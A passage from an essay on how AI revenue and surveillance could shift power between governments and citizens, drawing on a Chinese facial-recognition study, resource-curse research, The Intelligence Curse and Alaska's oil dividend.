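Something else, such as rapid economic growth, might have caused both the protests and the purchases, so the researchers used the weather as a kind of natural experiment. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm can determine whether a local protest goes ahead, but it has no obvious effect on what the police buy months later. Counting only the unrest explained by the weather, the researchers found a larger effect of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

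It was harder to tell whether the technology reduced unrest, because the police had bought it where they expected trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared how much unrest rose in different places when the weather favoured protest. In places that had one standard deviation more facial-recognition AI, such weather had about a quarter less effect on unrest. Where the police had also bought more high-resolution cameras, the reduction was about half. Cameras alone didn't suppress unrest, and neither did AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools. These estimates are less certain than those for purchases. In the simplest version of the test, the reduction of a quarter is significant only at the 10% level, a fairly loose standard.

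The suppliers gained as well. Within two years of its first security contract from a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49%. Some of these were for commercial customers. The contracts also roughly tripled the chance that a company would begin exporting. The researchers think access to government data helped, in addition to the money, because a company can use what it learns from police video in products for shops.

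The government and its suppliers therefore came to depend on each other. The police got a tool for controlling protest, and the companies got income and data that made them stronger. A company in that position has little reason to refuse the next order. The researchers found this through contracts, which suggests that a government doesn't have to own a company to share an interest in surveillance with it.

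A year after buying the technology, police departments hired fewer people, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This smaller result bears on the Forethought argument because it is some evidence that AI replaces the people who would otherwise have to face a crowd. It doesn't show that any of them would have refused orders.

Beraja and colleagues don't think China's political stability comes mainly from AI, or that its AI industry grew mainly out of repression. Their data end before chatbots became common, so they don't cover models that can read millions of private messages.

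Much of the cycle would work differently in a democracy. Americans have a legal right to protest and can sue the police, local voters can remove officials who buy unpopular technology, and AI companies have plenty of other customers. Anthropic gave up defence business rather than allow its model to be used for mass surveillance of Americans, which would be a much more dangerous choice for a Chinese supplier. But the technical part of the cycle could carry over. Facial recognition works as well for an elected government as for an unelected one, and a security contract can improve a supplier's other products in any country. The researchers compare the effect on innovation with that of American military research. The main protections for people in a democracy are law and competition, but another supplier took Anthropic's place within hours.

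### What oil money does to governments

A government that taxes wages has a reason to want its citizens to be educated, healthy and employed, and it has to persuade them to pay. A rentier state lives mainly on income from a resource instead of taxes on its citizens, and political scientists have argued since the 1970s that such states can ignore their people more easily.

In Ross's (2013) review of the research, *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, the most robust finding is that oil helps autocratic governments survive. When Ross wrote, no country with a high oil and gas income had successfully become democratic since 1960. The usual explanation is that rulers use the money to lower taxes, reward supporters and buy off challengers. Another is that oil income makes holding office more valuable, so leaders try harder to stay in power.

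Haber and Menaldo challenged this research by comparing each country with its own past, using records going back to 1800. They found that the link between oil and autocracy disappeared or even reversed. Andersen and Ross replied that the link appeared only after the 1970s. They argued that oil didn't strengthen autocrats until many governments nationalised their oil industries that decade and began to receive most of the profits.

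The evidence is much less clear for countries that are already democratic. Some studies find that oil makes democracies more stable, some find no effect, and others find that it can help bring down democracies in poorer countries. Results from within democracies are more relevant to the United States. Studies of American, Brazilian and Argentine politics found that windfalls tended to keep elected local officials in office longer. In Brazil, a 10% rise in federal funding came with a rise of 10 to 12 percentage points in the corruption that auditors detected.

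An incumbent who wins because voters are better off hasn't necessarily damaged democracy. Still, a president who could take credit for a growing AI dividend would have an advantage that challengers couldn't match.

### From oil to AI

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) apply the argument about oil states to AI that can replace most human labour. Governments and companies now invest in people because people produce income for them. If AI produced the income instead, the return on schools, health care and wages would fall, and so would people's bargaining power. Drago and Laine expect a stronger effect than oil's, because AI keeps improving, doesn't run out, and could also replace the workers whom an oil state still needs.

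*The Intelligence Curse* gives a second reason for powerful people to pay attention to everyone else: citizens can vote them out or revolt. That reason would remain even if citizens stopped providing tax revenue. The financial argument is most worrying when combined with the other two. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, and one autocrat ruled each for decades, but Oman rapidly expanded its public services while most people in Equatorial Guinea stayed very poor. Drago and Laine discuss research that attributes Oman's spending to its ruler's fear of revolt, but they doubt that fear would protect people from a ruler with AI surveillance and autonomous weapons.

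The current proposals would not free the US government from relying on taxpayers. It collects about $5 trillion a year, more than 80% of it from individual income taxes and payroll taxes. At a 5% annual payout, OpenAI's offer of 5% of its stock would bring in about $3 billion a year, less than 0.1% of federal revenue, and Sanders's $7 trillion fund would bring in $350 billion, about 7%. If the companies became ten times more valuable, the Sanders fund's payout would equal about 70% of today's federal revenue, and the comparison with an oil state would start to fit, particularly if wages had fallen.

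The government could end up in that position without owning any shares. *The Intelligence Curse* predicts that states will get their AI income from corporate taxes. These made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia about 75%. A tax that raised $350 billion from AI companies would make the government as dependent on them as a dividend of the same size. So the objection applies equally to the energy, token and profit taxes that Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier prefer to a public stake. It would apply even if Congress did nothing, because the existing corporate tax would bring in more as profits replaced wages.

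Taxing an industry may have different effects from running it. Ross describes a study of five oil-rich former Soviet countries by Luong and Weinthal, who concluded that oil weakened state institutions only where the government dominated the industry. Where private companies dominated, the state was likely to develop stronger fiscal institutions. The sample is small and the countries share a history, but the finding counts against Sanders's controlling stake more than against a tax or a block of non-voting shares.

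The analogy with oil is also imperfect. An oil state typically sells to foreigners, so its income continues even if its own people are poor. American AI companies sell a lot to American businesses, which need customers of their own. *The Intelligence Curse* replies that companies and states could eventually trade mostly with one another, producing what their owners want. That would require AI to replace far more human work than it has so far.

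### Norway, Alaska and earlier institutions

Norway is the usual counterexample. It became rich from oil and remained one of the world's strongest democracies. *The Intelligence Curse* attributes this to good government that predated the oil, and doubts that many countries could copy it. Norway also continued to tax its citizens heavily. If oil supplies 30% of the state's revenue, the rest still has to come from elsewhere, so Norwegian politicians have always had to care whether people work.

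A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The Intelligence Curse* objects to comparing Norway with the Democratic Republic of the Congo, because the countries differ in too many ways to show that good institutions alone explain their different outcomes. Data from many countries are more informative. *Institutions and the Resource Curse* (Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, 2006) models why resources help some economies and harm others, and tests the model on 87 countries.

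In the model, business people can either produce goods or spend their time trying to grab resource income, for example through lobbying or corruption. Three quantities decide which they choose:

- *R* is the country's total resource income.
- *P* is the total profit if everybody produces.
- λ (the Greek letter lambda) is how much resource income a producer receives for each dollar that a grabber receives. It is close to 0 where the law is weak and reaches 1 where grabbing brings no advantage.

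Everybody produces as long as λ is at least *R* / (*R* + *P*).

Suppose a country has 1,000 business people who would each earn $80,000 from production, so that *P* is $80 million, and that λ is 0.4. If *R* is $20 million, each of them also receives $20,000 of resource income, for a total of $100,000. A grabber would get $20,000 / 0.4, or $50,000, so nobody switches. If *R* rises to $80 million, a producer earns $160,000 but a grabber could get $200,000, so some people stop producing. The institutions are the same, but they are no longer good enough to keep everyone producing, because the required λ has risen from 0.2 to 0.5.

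After that point, more resource income makes the whole country poorer. Producers in this model buy from one another, so each person who leaves production lowers the profits of those who remain.

The data fit this reasonably well. Mehlum and colleagues scored institutions from 0 to 1 by combining the rule of law, the quality of the bureaucracy, corruption, and the risks that a government would seize property or break contracts. At a score of 0.5, raising resource exports by 10 percentage points of national income reduced yearly growth by about 0.7 percentage points. The harm disappeared at 0.93, a score that only 15 of the 87 countries reached, including the United States, Norway, Canada and Australia.

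This is only partly encouraging for the United States, because the study measured economic growth between 1965 and 1990, not democracy, and a country's institutions can get worse. *Cursed by Resources or Institutions?* (2006), a companion paper by the same economists, says that countries with bad institutions suffer a "double resource curse" if resources also damage the institutions. In a newer model described by Princeton University, a shock can push even a diversified economy into resource dependence, which may then be hard to escape.

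AI could raise *R* to a level that no rich democracy has had to manage. Unlike oil, it could also raise *P* by making other businesses more productive, and then the standard that institutions have to meet might not rise. The outcome depends largely on whether the gains spread across the economy or stay with a few developers. Investors, at least, would also see a compulsory transfer of half the industry's shares as raising the seizure risk that the index measures.

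Alaska is a closer test of what happens when a government stops taxing people's wages. It abolished its personal income tax in 1980, relied mostly on oil revenue, and paid its first dividend in 1982. Alaskans still vote officials out and sue them. Governor Bill Walker halved the money for the dividend in 2016 and later dropped his re-election campaign. Mike Dunleavy won the 2018 race after promising larger payments. But Alaska is part of a larger democracy, and its residents pay federal income tax and are protected by federal courts, so it can't show what would happen in a country whose government relied on AI for revenue.

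### Paying citizens directly

Some development economists have suggested that oil states give their oil revenue to citizens and then tax part of it back. Officials would have to ask for money before spending it, and people would notice what the government took. An AI fund that paid every resident could work the same way.

Experiments suggest that people watch taxes more closely than windfalls. In *Keeping the Public Purse*, Paler (2013) ran an experiment with 1,863 people in Indonesia. Ross reports that participants monitored officials more when encouraged to think of public money as taxes, but not when it was presented as a windfall. In laboratory games in Uganda, *Taxation, Loss Aversion, and Accountability* (2016) found that taxation increased people's willingness to punish a leader who misused the money by 12%, and by 30% among those with the most experience of paying taxes. The explanation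 is that people resent losing something they already had more than missing out on a gain.

*Accountability and taxation* (Sjursen, 2023) reports an experiment in which people demanded more accountability when they had both earned the money by working and held it before the government took it. Citizens would hold an AI dividend before it was taxed, but they would not have worked for it. This is a reason to doubt that partly taxing back a dividend would make them more demanding.

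Other research suggests that the work may not be essential. Alvarado et al. (2024) summarise earlier experiments as indicating that what matters may be a sense of ownership over the public budget, which a government or campaign can create without a tax. In experiments in Uganda and Ghana, simple measures could make people feel that oil and aid money was theirs, and they then demanded as much from leaders as taxpayers did. Most of this evidence comes from short experiments in poorer countries, and nobody knows how long the feeling would last. Alaska's long fights over its dividend suggest that it can last for decades, although people may guard their own payment more carefully than the rest of the budget.

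The rules for the payments also affect how much power officials gain. Sacks feared that a government would make benefits depend on approved behaviour, and a household with no wages would find it hard to resist. An equal payment to every resident leaves officials little to decide. If the law attached conditions, such as retraining or a clean record, someone would have to decide whether each household met them, and an agency that wanted to save money might give that job to AI.
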